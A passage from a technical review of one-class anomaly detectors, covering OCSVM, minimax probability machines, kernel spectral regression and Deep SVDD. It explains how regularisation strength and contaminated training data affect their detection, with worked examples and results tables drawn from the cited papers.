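The regularisation weight is therefore the amount of movement that the classifier has to withstand. Moving one point a distance d raises its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖d, so an opponent with a total movement budget of B can raise the total loss by at most B‖w‖. The opponent can reach this bound by taking a point that is already on the wrong side of the boundary and moving it a distance B in the worst direction. The usual penalty uses ‖w‖² instead of ‖w‖, but the two problems have the same solutions once the weight is adjusted.

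The training points must share the budget B, because if each of 1,000 points could move a distance B independently, the harm could reach 1,000 times B‖w‖ and the equivalent penalty would be 1,000 times as heavy. Xu and colleagues regard this as too cautious for ordinary noise, which rarely pushes every point in its most damaging direction at once. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) generalises the idea from individual points to the whole distribution. The budget is then a Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that points must move to turn one distribution into another, and it again equals the regularisation weight.

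The equivalence also requires that no plane separate the two classes perfectly, because the opponent needs a misclassified point to attack. With a Gaussian kernel, a separating plane always exists in feature space. Xu and colleagues point out that the penalised loss is then only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

The same difficulty arises with one class. If every label is +1, the origin takes the place of the second class, and with a Gaussian kernel, a plane can always separate the origin from the data. The hinge-loss theorem therefore gives only an upper bound in this case.

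When ρ takes its best value for each w, training the OCSVM minimises ½‖w‖² − m(w), where m(w) is the average output of the lowest-scoring share ν of the training points. For 1,000 points and ν = 0.05, m(w) is the average over the lowest 50. In finance, such an average over the tail of a distribution is called conditional value-at-risk, and *Novelty detection on path space* (2025) reviews the OCSVM in these terms.

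*Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) contains the corresponding worst-case formula for the ν-SVM, a two-class relative of the OCSVM. If the points may move by an average distance ε, the tail average worsens by exactly ε‖w‖/ν, since the opponent concentrates all the movement on the worst share ν. Setting every label to +1 gives a one-class version, with distances measured in feature space:

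minimise ½‖w‖² − m(w) + ε‖w‖/ν.

This extension is an inference from the two-class formula. The extra term depends only on the length of w, and doubling w doubles m(w), so the best direction stays the same. Guarding against the worst case shortens w but does not change how the detector ranks inputs. The ordinary OCSVM ranking is already optimal for every ε below ν‖w‖, where w is the ordinary solution. A larger ν raises that limit. In the example with nine identical points and one stray, the limit rises from 0.14 at ν = 0.2 to 0.41 at ν = 0.5.

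*Overlapping Clustering Models, and One (class) SVM to Bind Them All* (2018) gives a related proof that small errors in the training data do little harm. Its OCSVM has no slack, and w has a length of at most 1. If no training point moves more than ε, the offset of the plane changes by at most ε, and w by at most a constant times ε. The constant is large when the plane lies close to the origin. The proof covers small errors in every point, but not a single point that moves very far.

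All these results cover only the normal class, because the worst-case loss rises when the detector rejects a normal point that has moved but not when it accepts a corrupted input. A norm penalty also applies equally to every direction in feature space. *Anomaly Detection Under Uncertainty Using Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach* (2023) instead gives each training point its own mean and covariance (how much each feature varies and how the features vary together), so the boundary can allow for different noise in different measurements.

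### The minimax probability machine

The single-class minimax probability machine (MPM) limits false alarms while assuming nothing about the normal data except their mean and covariance. In *Robust Novelty Detection with Single-Class MPM*, Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and Jordan look for a plane that leaves at least a share q of the normal data on the accepted side for every distribution with that mean and covariance. Among these planes, they choose the one farthest from the origin relative to the spread of the data, which keeps the accepted region small.

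A plane qualifies if the average output is at least

κ(q) = √(q / (1 − q))

standard deviations above the threshold. For q = 0.95, κ is 4.36. If the outputs had a Gaussian distribution, 1.64 standard deviations would be enough to keep false alarms at 5%. The larger margin allows for strange distributions, such as one with 5% of its outputs 4.36 standard deviations below the mean and the other 95% just above it. With Gaussian outputs, the cautious threshold would flag only about one normal input in 150,000.

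The guarantee holds only if the mean and covariance are correct, but the program estimates both from the training data. Lanckriet and colleagues tested the method on several standard datasets, training on 80% of one class and treating the other class as anomalies. For one class of the breast cancer data, the guaranteed maximum false alarm rate was 20% and the actual rate was 5.9%. For one class of the sonar data, the maximum was 5% and the actual rate was 17.3%.

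They therefore add allowances for estimation errors. An allowance for the mean has no effect on the direction of the plane. For a given plane, it only weakens the guarantee, much as the worst-case term left the OCSVM ranking unchanged. An allowance for the covariance does change the direction. If Σ is the estimated covariance matrix, x̄ the mean and r the size of the possible error, then w is proportional to

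(Σ + rI)⁻¹ x̄.

Here I is the identity matrix, so the formula adds r to the variance of every feature. This is a familiar form of regularisation, and a larger r makes it stronger.

Suppose a machine has two independent sensor readings, the first with mean 2 and variance 4, and the second with mean 1 and variance 0.01. Without regularisation, the weights w are (0.5, 100), so the output depends almost entirely on the steady second reading. At r = 1, the weights are much more even, at (0.4, 0.99).

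Lanckriet and colleagues found that without this allowance (r = 0), the detector missed few anomalies but raised far too many false alarms. This is direct evidence that regularisation strength affects a one-class detector. However, they compared r = 0 only with a value tuned by cross-validation, and their anomalies were members of another class rather than corrupted inputs.

Kwok, Tsang and Zurada (2007), in *A Class of Single-Class Minimax Probability Machines for Novelty Detection*, report the opposite problem, that the MPM misses too many outliers. Both groups call their problem a high false-negative rate, but Lanckriet and colleagues mean false alarms and Kwok and colleagues mean misses. The two findings are compatible because an underestimated covariance puts the threshold too close to the normal data, which causes false alarms, while the worst-case margin puts it too far away, which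 causes misses.

Kwok and colleagues propose a second detector that considers the most favourable distribution instead of the least favourable. Its plane has the same direction, but for q = 0.95 the threshold lies 0.23 standard deviations above the mean. If the outputs were Gaussian, this detector would flag 59% of normal inputs. Their third version puts the threshold halfway between the first two thresholds, 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, where it would flag about 2%. On four real datasets, the third version balanced false alarms and misses better than either of the others.

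All three versions rank inputs identically, so they have the same AUROC. The misses that Kwok and colleagues describe come from a cautious threshold, which an operator can adjust without retraining. Changing r, however, alters the ranking.

### What happens with unlimited normal data

Consistency theory concerns what a detector converges to as the training set grows. Most consistency proofs for support vector machines let λ shrink towards zero as this happens. In the OCSVM, λ cannot shrink to zero, because it helps to determine how much of the data the boundary encloses. Therefore, in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, Vert and Vert (2006) hold λ fixed and let the kernel width shrink at a suitable rate. They use the hinge-loss form of the OCSVM and a Gaussian kernel scaled so that its total area is 1.

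As the kernel narrows, the penalty approaches λ times the integral of f(x)². It then no longer ties the output at one point to the output nearby, so training in effect solves a separate problem at each x. If p(x) is the density of the normal data there, the best output a minimises

p(x) max(0, 1 − a) + λa².

The answer is a = p(x)/(2λ), or 1 if that ratio exceeds 1. Vert and Vert prove that the detector's output converges to this function, which is the true density capped at 2λ and then divided by 2λ. Suppose the density is 0.4 in the middle of the normal data, 0.1 near the edge and 0.01 in a gap. With λ = 0.25, the outputs are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.02. With λ = 0.05, they are 1, 1 and 0.1, so the output no longer distinguishes the middle from the edge.

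A larger λ shrinks the output in sparse regions but preserves the ranking of points by density over a wider range of densities. In the large-sample limit, λ determines which density levels the detector can recover (those below 2λ) and does not smooth the boundary. In a finite sample, most of the smoothing comes from the kernel width.

The convergence can be extremely slow. For a density that is not too irregular, the bound on the excess training loss shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(4+3d)), where n is the number of training points and d is the number of dimensions. Halving the bound takes about 11 times as much data in one dimension and about 130,000 times as much in ten. Consistency therefore gives little assurance for a detector that works on raw images with thousands of pixels.

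Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort (2015), in *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation*, show how the theory can fail in a finite sample. They wanted the smallest region that holds 95% of a mixture of Gaussians. When they chose ν in the standard way to match the 95%, no kernel width gave a good approximation. An OCSVM with ν = 0.4 captured the shape of the tail much better, but its boundary left out far too much of the data. They then set a new threshold on held-out data. The improvement with larger ν fits the limit that Vert and Vert derived, since a larger ν corresponds to a larger λ, which raises the cut-off above the density at the desired boundary.

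### Stability against sensitivity

The smoothness bound also limits the detection of corruption. If a clean input has an output that is h above the threshold, no change smaller than

h / (‖w‖ √(2γ))

can set off an alarm. With γ = 0.5 and h = 0.5, this distance is 0.5 when ‖w‖ = 1 and 0.05 when ‖w‖ = 10. The bound applies equally to a harmless change in lighting and to the first specks of dirt on a lens.

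Detection depends on how far corruption moves the output relative to the spread of outputs for clean inputs, so a flatter output does not always make detection worse. If regularisation halves every output and the operator halves the threshold, the detector flags the same inputs as before. Regularisation affects detection when it changes the ratio of movement to spread, as it does for the machine with two sensor readings.

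Suppose both readings are Gaussian and the operator sets the threshold three standard deviations below the average output, using the variances estimated in training. The table compares the two versions of the detector.

| | r = 0 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate if the training estimates are correct | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| False-alarm rate if the second reading really has variance 0.09 | 16% | 0.2% |
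| Detection rate when the second reading drops by 0.3 | 49% | 0.4% |
| Detection rate when the first reading drops by 6 | 0.3% | 49% |

The last two rows assume that the training estimates are correct. Each drop is three standard deviations of its reading. The unregularised detector detects the small drop in the steady reading, but it also raises many false alarms if the training data understate how much that reading normally varies. With r = 1, the detector tolerates that error but almost entirely misses the small drop. It detects the large drop in the first reading much better, because regularisation redistributes the weight between the two readings.

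The same trade-off could affect images. Neighbouring pixels in clean photographs usually have similar values, so the differences between them are steady, like the second reading. Mild random noise disturbs these small differences but barely affects overall brightness, so a strongly regularised detector may be especially likely to miss it.

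## What happens when the training data are contaminated?

A detector trained on contaminated data may learn to accept the faults it should flag. In *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2023) measured how detection worsens as the share of anomalies in the training data grows. They trained Deep SVDD, a network that maps normal data close to a fixed centre, on images of one handwritten digit from MNIST, and mixed in random images of the other nine. Averaged over the ten digits, the AUROC fell from 0.910 at 0.1% contamination to 0.858 at 5%, 0.824 at 10% and 0.770 at 20%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, it fell from 0.802 to 0.684 over the same range.

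Such experiments test the effect of contamination directly. But their test anomalies are mostly members of other classes, so we can only infer that contamination also makes a detector worse at flagging blurred or noisy inputs.

The effect of very light contamination is hard to separate from chance. In *Near Out-of-Distribution Detection for Low-Resolution Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures*, Bauw, Velasco-Forero and colleagues (2022) simulated radar echoes from helicopter-like targets with one, two, four or six rotor blades. They used one type as the normal data and added 1% of another. Deep SVDD's AUROC fell from 0.830 to 0.808, a smaller change than the standard deviation of 0.07 across ten runs. However, AUROC fell for all four deep detectors in the experiment, by between 0.023 and 0.040. Deep RPO lost as much as Deep SVDD, even though it measures distances from the median of the network's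 outputs, which a few outliers barely move. This is perhaps because the network had already learned to map the contaminating examples close to the normal ones.

Bauw and colleagues also tried labelling the same 1% correctly and training Deep SVDD to push those examples away from the centre. The AUROC then rose to 0.939, so labelling the bad examples helped far more than removing them would have. In all these runs they kept the version of the network that did best on validation data, which requires labelled anomalies and may have hidden some of the harm from contamination.

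### Scattered errors and tight clusters

The arrangement of the bad examples matters as well as their number. In the contamination test by Castellanos and Mozharovskyi, an OCSVM accepted a cluster of anomalies that made up 10% of the training set, even though ν was 0.15, which might seem high enough to leave them all outside the boundary.

An example with 200 training points shows why it does not. Of these, 180 are normal and practically identical, and the other 20 are anomalies with no similarity to the normal points. At ν = 0.15, no point can have a weight above 1/(0.15 × 200) = 1/30.

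Suppose first that the anomalies are scattered, so that each is similar only to itself. An anomaly's weighted similarity to the training set is then at most 1/30, or 0.033. Even if all 20 anomalies have the maximum weight, the normal points still share a third of the total weight. Each normal point therefore has a weighted similarity of 0.33, which becomes the threshold, and the detector rejects all 20 anomalies.

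If the 20 anomalies are practically identical to each other, their similarities add up, and the best solution gives half of the total weight to each group. The cap permits this because 20 points can hold up to 20/30 of the weight. Both groups then have a weighted similarity of 0.5, exactly at the threshold, so the detector accepts both.

With m anomalies among n training points, this idealised detector rejects scattered errors once ν exceeds (m + 1)/n, which is 0.105 here. It rejects a tight cluster of errors only once ν exceeds 2m/n, or 0.2. Real normal data vary, and some normal points at the edge also fall outside the boundary, so a real detector may need a larger ν.

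The clusters in the actual test were centred at (−1, −1) and (2, 2), about 4.2 apart, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Some points from both clusters therefore fell in the gap between them, which helps to explain why the OCSVM accepted the gap as well.

Loss depth, which measures how hard it is to separate a new input from the training set, did better in this test because it weights a cluster by its share of the data. In the idealised example with λ = 1, an input among the normal points has a depth of 0.998. An input inside the anomalous cluster has a depth of 0.798, only slightly higher than the 0.773 for an input in empty space.

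Ignoring small clusters is a disadvantage if the cluster is legitimate. Twenty night-time photographs among 180 daytime ones would form a similar cluster, and the method would reject later night-time images. The training data alone can't show whether a small cluster consists of errors or of a rare kind of normal input.

The two kinds of contamination are also likely to do different harm once the detector is in use. A scattered error makes the detector accept a small region around one bad example, and later inputs may never fall in that region. A cluster is more dangerous because the same fault can easily recur. If a camera's lens was smeared during part of the recording, the detector could learn to accept smeared images. The lens example is an inference from the geometry, since none of these experiments used images taken through a dirty one.

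### Kernel spectral regression

Arashloo and Kittler (2019), in *Robust One-Class Kernel Spectral Regression*, varied regularisation strength and contamination together. Their method trains a function

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

to output 1 for every training point. Here k is a Gaussian kernel and αᵢ is the coefficient of training point xᵢ. The detector flags a new input if its output is too low.

The idea comes from Fisher's criterion for classification, which favours projections that put members of the same class close together and different classes far apart. In the ideal case, all the normal data land on a single point. As in the OCSVM, the origin stands in for the missing second class. Earlier versions found the projection through a costly eigenvalue decomposition, but regression reduces the task to a system of linear equations,

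Kα = y,

where K is the table of similarities between training points and y is a list of ones.

The original method has no penalty. With a Gaussian kernel and no duplicate points, the equations have an exact solution, so the function outputs exactly 1 for every training point, including the corrupted ones. It therefore cannot rank the training points, and it gives a new copy of a corrupted training point the same output as a normal one.

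Arashloo and Kittler therefore add a Tikhonov penalty, also known as ridge regression:

minimise ‖Kα − y‖² + λ αᵀKα.

The term αᵀKα is the squared length of the vector w in feature space, the quantity that the OCSVM also penalises. The solution is

α = (K + λI)⁻¹y.

Suppose the training set contains nine nearly identical normal points, a tight cluster of three anomalies and one isolated anomaly, with no similarity between the groups. The output for a group of m points is then m/(m + λ), where λ is the regularisation strength. At λ = 0, the output is 1 for all three groups. At λ = 1, it is 0.9 for the normal points, 0.75 for the cluster and 0.5 for the isolated anomaly. The penalty lowers the output most for points that have few similar points in the training set.

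Their second version replaces the Tikhonov penalty with a sparsity penalty, λ Σ|αᵢ|, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. In the same example, the output for a group of m points is 1 − λ/(2m), or zero if that is negative. At λ = 2 this gives 0.89 for the normal points, 0.67 for the cluster and 0 for the isolated anomaly. The sparse detector is also faster to use, because it compares a new input with only the few training points with nonzero coefficients.

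Both versions also update the labels. After the first fit, the algorithm replaces each target of 1 with the function's output, rescales the coefficients and fits again. A training point with a low output gets a lower target, so the next fit is penalised less for giving it a low output. The table shows the output for the anomaly divided by the output for the normal points in the example under the Tikhonov penalty.

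| λ | Isolated anomaly, first fit | Isolated anomaly, fifth fit | Cluster of three, first fit | Cluster of three, fifth fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.0003 | 0.49 | 0.03 |

The isolated anomaly loses influence much faster than the cluster, as it did in the OCSVM. But the cluster of three could equally be a rare kind of normal data, which repeated relabelling would also suppress.

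### Results on faces, digits and objects

Arashloo and Kittler tested the method on three image collections. For faces, the normal data were 30 images of one person, represented by features from a deep network, and they repeated the test for ten people. For MNIST, the normal data were 50 images of the digit 3. For COIL-100, a collection of objects photographed from many angles, the normal data were 36 views of one object. In each case, the training data were contaminated with images of other people, digits or objects, and the detectors had to distinguish new normal images from new anomalies.

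The experiments varied the Tikhonov weight λ directly, comparing zero, three other values and a value from a formula at contamination rates from 5% to 50%. The method performed worst overall without a penalty. Raising λ towards the value from the formula gradually made the detector more robust on all three collections. The sparse version also became gradually more robust as the share of zero coefficients rose from 50% to 90%. For both penalties, stronger regularisation slightly reduced detection when contamination was low.

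The formula for λ does not require labelled anomalies. It is designed to minimise the relative change in the coefficients when some labels are wrong. If the smallest eigenvalue of K is close to zero, as is common with a Gaussian kernel, the formula gives a λ of about 1.

The next table shows the AUROC averaged over contamination rates from 10% to 50%. The Parzen method estimates the density of the training data by adding up an input's similarities to all the training points. The k-means method measures an input's distance to the nearest of five cluster centres.

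| Method | Faces | MNIST | COIL-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tikhonov penalty with relabelling | 0.968 | 0.871 | 0.996 |
| Sparsity penalty with relabelling | 0.959 | 0.839 | 0.972 |
| Original method, no penalty | 0.936 | 0.827 | 0.968 |
| SVDD | 0.937 | 0.831 | 0.946 |
| Parzen | 0.948 | 0.829 | 0.999 |
| k-means | 0.943 | 0.832 | 0.995 |

Regularisation helps more as contamination increases. On the faces, it improved the AUROC by about 0.03 on average, but by more than 0.10 at 50% contamination.

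Parzen is a limiting case of the regularised method. When λ is very large, the coefficients from the first fit become almost equal, and f(x) ranks inputs by their total similarity to the training set. On one collection, COIL-100, this extreme smoothing outperformed the regularised method, at least with the kernel widths used here.

The bad half of the training set came from many different classes, which helps explain why some detectors still worked. On MNIST, the 50 bad images were spread over nine digits, so the digit 3 was still by far the largest group. If all 50 had shown the digit 8, there would have been no way to tell from the training data that 3 was the normal digit. The training sets were small, with at most 100 images, and the MNIST and COIL-100 results each come from a single normal class.

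### Is it the penalty or the relabelling?

The experiment with λ does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because relabelling was active throughout. At λ = 0 the function reproduces its labels exactly, so updating them changes nothing. Raising λ above zero therefore both adds the penalty and allows relabelling to change the labels.

Among positive values, λ mainly sets the speed of relabelling. In the example with three groups, every new fit multiplies a group's output by m/(m + λ). The largest group's output shrinks least, so it eventually dominates for any positive λ. In general, repeated fitting converges to the leading eigenvector of K, which does not depend on λ. If every run had reached this end point, all positive values of λ would have produced the same detector. But performance changed gradually with λ, which suggests that the runs stopped earlier. Arashloo and Kittler found that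 the coefficients settled in as few as five iterations on average, but coefficients that change little at each iteration can still be moving slowly towards a distant end point.

A cleaner experiment, which Arashloo and Kittler did not run, would vary λ while keeping every label at 1. Another of their tests gives some idea of what relabelling contributes. They gave the algorithm the true number of bad examples, and after each fit it labelled that many of the lowest-scoring examples 0 and the rest 1. On MNIST, this raised the AUROC from 0.871 to 0.888 for the Tikhonov version and from 0.838 to 0.898 for the sparse version. Better relabelling helped even with a penalty in place, although an operator would rarely know the exact number of bad examples.

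SVDD benefited less from knowing how many training examples were bad. This number does not help if the detector excludes the wrong examples. SVDD's AUROC rose from 0.949 to 0.975 on COIL-100 but fell from 0.823 to 0.775 on MNIST.

The regularised method can also help clean a training set. It ranked the training images with an AUROC of 0.875 on MNIST and 0.965 on the faces, so someone checking the lowest-ranked images first would find errors much faster than someone checking at random.

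In *Robust one-class classification using deep kernel spectral regression*, Mohammad and Arashloo (2024) extended the method to a deep network that learns its features and the regression together. They attribute its robustness to the Tikhonov penalty and report that it outperforms other leading methods on several contaminated datasets. These results do not show how much the penalty contributes, because the new version also learns different features.

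### Interpolation in deep networks

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deep One-Class Classification via Interpolated Gaussian Descriptor* that Deep SVDD is sensitive to contamination because it overfits. Their detector, the Interpolated Gaussian Descriptor (IGD), has three parts. An autoencoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from it. A Gaussian classifier scores how far that list is from the centre of the normal data, relative to the typical distance. An interpolation penalty acts as a regulariser.

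To compute the penalty, the autoencoder mixes the compressed versions of two training images and decodes the mixture into a new image. A second network, the critic, estimates the proportions of the mixture. The autoencoder is trained to prevent the critic from estimating them correctly, so points between two normal images must also decode into plausible images. This smooths the representation and makes it harder for the autoencoder to place a few odd examples in a separate region.

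Chen and colleagues tested IGD on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and on MVTec AD, which contains photographs of manufactured products, some with defects such as dents. The table also includes a version of Deep SVDD to which they added the same loss for reconstructing the image.

| Dataset | Contamination | Deep SVDD | Deep SVDD with reconstruction | IGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
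| CIFAR-10 | none | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.837 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.750 | 0.769 | 0.825 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.712 | 0.745 | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.672 | 0.707 | 0.812 |
| MVTec AD | none | 0.858 | 0.783 | 0.926 |
| MVTec AD | 1% | 0.852 | 0.787 | 0.936 |
| MVTec AD | 5% | 0.839 | 0.773 | 0.932 |
| MVTec AD | 10% | 0.818 | 0.769 | 0.936 |

On CIFAR-10, Deep SVDD's score fell by 0.089 between the clean and the most contaminated training sets, while IGD's fell by only 0.025. On MVTec AD, IGD did slightly better with contamination than without it, but this is unlikely to be a real benefit. Chen and colleagues contaminated the training set by moving anomalies into it from the test set, so each row uses a slightly different test set, and differences of 0.01 mean little.

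Their percentages are also shares of the test anomalies that they moved into the training set, not shares of the training set itself. With the usual split of CIFAR-10, moving 10% of the anomalies adds 900 images to 5,000 normal ones, so about 15% of the training set was anomalous. On MVTec AD, the same 10% is about 126 of more than 3,700 training images, or about 3%. The amount of contamination may therefore explain part of the difference in results between the two datasets.

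On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues also measured what each part of IGD contributes. Adding the interpolation penalty raised the AUROC from 0.819 to 0.836 with clean data and from 0.781 to 0.812 at 10% contamination. The gain was almost twice as large with contaminated data, as one would expect if regularisation protects against bad examples. However, the gain was even larger, at 0.037, when they trained on only a fifth of the clean data, so the benefit is not specific to contamination. They compared training with and without the penalty, so these results do not show the effect of making it stronger.

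### Bounded losses

A bounded loss limits directly how much one bad example can cost. Deep SVDD penalises the squared distance d² from the centre, which grows without limit. The Gaussian classifier in IGD instead uses

1 − exp(−d²/σ²),

where σ sets the scale of ordinary distances. This loss is close to d²/σ² for small distances, but it never exceeds 1. Once a point is far away, moving the centre towards it hardly reduces the loss. The Gaussian kernel limits distances with the same formula, so a bounded loss gives a deep network a protection that kernel methods get from the kernel.

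In the earlier example, the training values are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and the mistaken 20. Their mean, 5, is the best centre under the squared loss. One way to minimise the bounded loss is to give each point a weight of exp(−d²/σ²), where d is its distance from the current centre, move the centre to the weighted mean, and repeat. With σ = 4 and a start at 5, the centre moves to 2.65, then 2.15, then 2.03, and settles at 2 because the value 20 has practically no influence.

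As with the width of a Gaussian kernel, a very large σ restores the influence of distant errors. A very small σ makes the detector ignore ordinary variation. The result also depends on where the search starts. A search that began at 20 would stay there because it would treat all the normal values as outliers. The influence of repeated copies of the same error still adds up, as it does with a bounded kernel.

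Results from Chen and colleagues allow a rough comparison with regularisation. On clean CIFAR-10 data, Deep SVDD with reconstruction scored 0.795, and the Gaussian classifier with the same reconstruction loss but no interpolation penalty scored 0.819. At 10% contamination, they scored 0.707 and 0.781, so the Gaussian classifier's advantage grew from 0.024 to 0.074. The interpolation penalty added another 0.031. Most of the protection seems to come from the Gaussian classifier. Its bounded loss is probably one reason, but it also re-estimates the centre during training, while Deep SVDD keeps it fixed.

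Alnofaie's (2026) dissertation, *Robust Deep Learning One-Class Classification*, combines least-squares SVDD with a deep network and replaces the squared error with a bounded loss. This loss is derived from correntropy, a measure of similarity that barely changes once two values are far apart. Training alternates between updating the training points' weights, the sphere and the network, much like the repeated weighting in the example above.

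Alnofaie reports lower miss rates (Type II errors) in simulations and real applications, especially with noisy or contaminated data. This supports using bounded losses, but a miss rate is hard to interpret without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

The adjustable power penalty in *Slack Norm Support Vector Data Description* does not provide this protection, because the penalty on a point grows without limit as its distance increases, at every permitted power (1 or more). The method's gains in AUROC came from clean training sets, so they are not evidence that it is robust to contamination. A power below 1 would reduce the influence of distant points, but it would also make the problem non-convex, so training could get stuck in a poor solution.

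### Down-weighting suspect examples

Kim and colleagues reduce the weight of suspect examples without changing the detector's basic loss. They first train the detector as usual and compute an anomaly score s for every training example. Each example then gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + exp(4(s − m)/g)),

where m is the median score and g is the distance from the median to the lowest or the highest score, whichever is nearer. The weight is 0.98 at a distance g below the median, 0.5 at the median and 0.02 at a distance g above it. The detector trains again with these weights, and the process repeats. Examples that lose weight usually get higher scores in the next round and so lose still more.

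The method does not need to know the contamination rate, but it always treats half of the training data as suspect. At 0.1% contamination, almost all the examples above the median are normal, yet they still get weights below 0.5. This may explain why the method sometimes worsens detection when contamination is low. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, it lowered Deep SVDD's AUROC from 0.746 to 0.736 at 5% contamination and from 0.802 to 0.781 at 0.1%.

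The benefits are clearer at higher contamination rates and on tabular data. The next table compares ordinary Deep SVDD, the reweighted version, and soft-boundary Deep SVDD, which has a ν setting like the OCSVM's. Kim and colleagues set ν to the true contamination rate, which a real user would not know.

| Dataset | Contamination | Deep SVDD | With reweighting | Soft boundary, ν = true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
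| Satellite | 31.6% | 0.682 | 0.807 | 0.624 |
| Arrhythmia | 14.6% | 0.747 | 0.800 | 0.625 |
| Cardio | 9.6% | 0.645 | 0.853 | 0.623 |
| Thyroid | 2.5% | 0.783 | 0.867 | 0.813 |
| Satimage-2 | 1.2% | 0.867 | 0.976 | 0.819 |
| MNIST | 20% | 0.770 | 0.782 | 0.746 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 0.684 | 0.706 | 0.591 |

Reweighting improved the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.21 on the five tabular datasets, but by only 0.01 to 0.02 on the two image datasets. An autoencoder gained less than Deep SVDD on most of the tabular datasets and got slightly worse on Cardio.

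One difficulty is deciding when to stop, because performance rises and falls from round to round and choosing the best round would require labelled anomalies. Kim and colleagues instead choose the round in which the fewest training examples cross the median score. On average across all the datasets, this rule achieved 59% of the improvement that the best round would have given.

On MNIST, the type of detector mattered more than the reweighting. At 20% contamination, a normalising flow (a network that estimates the density of the data) had an AUROC of 0.901 without reweighting, while Deep SVDD reached only 0.782 with it.

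Setting ν to the correct contamination rate may not be enough to deal with contamination. In the last column of the table, the soft boundary did worse than ordinary Deep SVDD on six of the seven datasets, even with the correct rate. The two versions have different losses, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of ν. But ν only determines roughly how many examples may lie outside the sphere, and the network can still learn features that put the anomalies inside it.

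## How are deep one-class networks regularised?

Unlike a kernel method, a deep one-class network learns its own features, so it can fit the normal data in many more ways, including one that fits perfectly but detects no anomalies. Regularisation must therefore also stop the network from discarding the information that distinguishes inputs. Ruff and colleagues call this a recurring question in their review of the field.

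### The two objectives of Deep SVDD

In 2018, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced Deep SVDD, which replaces the kernel's feature map with a neural network φ(x; W), where W stands for the network's weights. The soft-boundary version solves

minimise R² + (1/νn) Σ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² − R²) + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖².

The first two terms are those of SVDD, with the slack written out. In the third, Wˡ contains the weights of layer l, and ‖Wˡ‖² is the sum of their squares. This term is weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights in a neural network. The one-class version drops the radius and ν:

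minimise (1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖².

Both versions use the squared distance from the centre c as the anomaly score.

As in the kernel method, the setting ν bounds the share of training points outside the sphere. While the radius is fixed, only those outside points contribute to the gradient of the data loss, so a larger ν means that more of the data shapes the features. In the one-class version, every point contributes. The setting λ limits the size of the network's weights, and so how sharply the output can change when the input changes.

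On MNIST, the one-class version had an average AUROC of 0.948 and the soft-boundary version 0.935. On CIFAR-10 they scored 0.648 and 0.633, and a kernel OCSVM matched the higher score. Ruff and colleagues suggest that the one-class version did better because the training data were clean. They fixed λ at 10⁻⁶ throughout and reported only the better result from ν = 0.01 and 0.1, so the experiments don't show how regularisation strength affects detection.

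### How a network collapses

Networks collapse most easily when they have bias terms, constants that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. If training sets all the weights in one layer to zero, that layer's output depends only on its biases and is the same for every input. Training can then adjust the biases and the later layers until the final output is exactly the centre c. Every distance from the centre is then zero, the radius shrinks to zero, and the data terms of both objectives reach their lowest possible value. A sharp photograph, a smeared one and a blank one all score zero, so the detector does no better than chance.

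Ruff and colleagues block this route with three design rules.

- The network has no bias terms.
- It uses activation functions without a non-zero upper or lower limit, such as the ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A function with a limit can imitate a bias. For example, the sigmoid of 100x is practically 1 for every x above 0.1.
- The centre is fixed before training and must not be zero. A network whose weights are all zero outputs zero, so it would fit a centre at zero perfectly. If training could move the centre, it could move it there.

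The network was first trained as the compressing half of an autoencoder. Before Deep SVDD training started, the centre c was set to the network's average output on some of the training data.

The rules exclude a constant network, but a network can still lose most of the information in its inputs. If one pixel has the same positive value in every training image, the weight on that pixel can act as a bias, and the network can ignore the rest of the image. In *DROCC*, Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) say that such rules are often insufficient in practice. Leaving out the biases may also make the learned features worse.

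### Why weight decay is not enough

Weight decay shrinks the weights towards zero, and a network whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input. If the network has biases, this collapse minimises the objective for any penalty strength λ, because the data term and the weight penalty are both zero when every weight is zero and the last bias equals the centre c. Penalising the biases as well would hardly discourage collapse at λ = 10⁻⁶, since a centre of length 1 would add only 0.0000005 to the objective.

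If there are no biases, weight decay pulls the outputs towards zero and away from the centre. Take a network with a single weight, φ(x) = wx, a centre of 1, and two normal readings, 1.5 and 2.5. The best weight is

w = 2 / (4.25 + λ/2).

The table gives the resulting anomaly scores.

| Input | λ = 0 | λ = 8.5 | λ extremely large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (normal) | 0.09 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 2.5 (normal) | 0.03 | 0.17 | 1 |
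| 0 (anomaly) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 (anomaly) | 1.83 | 0.03 | 1 |

Without weight decay, both anomalies score above both normal readings. At λ = 8.5, the weight has halved, so the reading of 5 lands almost on the centre and scores as more normal than the normal readings. With an extremely large λ, all four inputs score the same. These values of λ are far larger than the 10⁻⁶ used in the experiments, where the penalty probably matters less than the network's architecture, starting weights and training time.

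### Keeping the outputs apart

Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, restored the bias terms and added one of two regularisers. The variance regulariser penalises the network when its outputs for a batch of training inputs are too similar:

max(0, d − average variance of the outputs).

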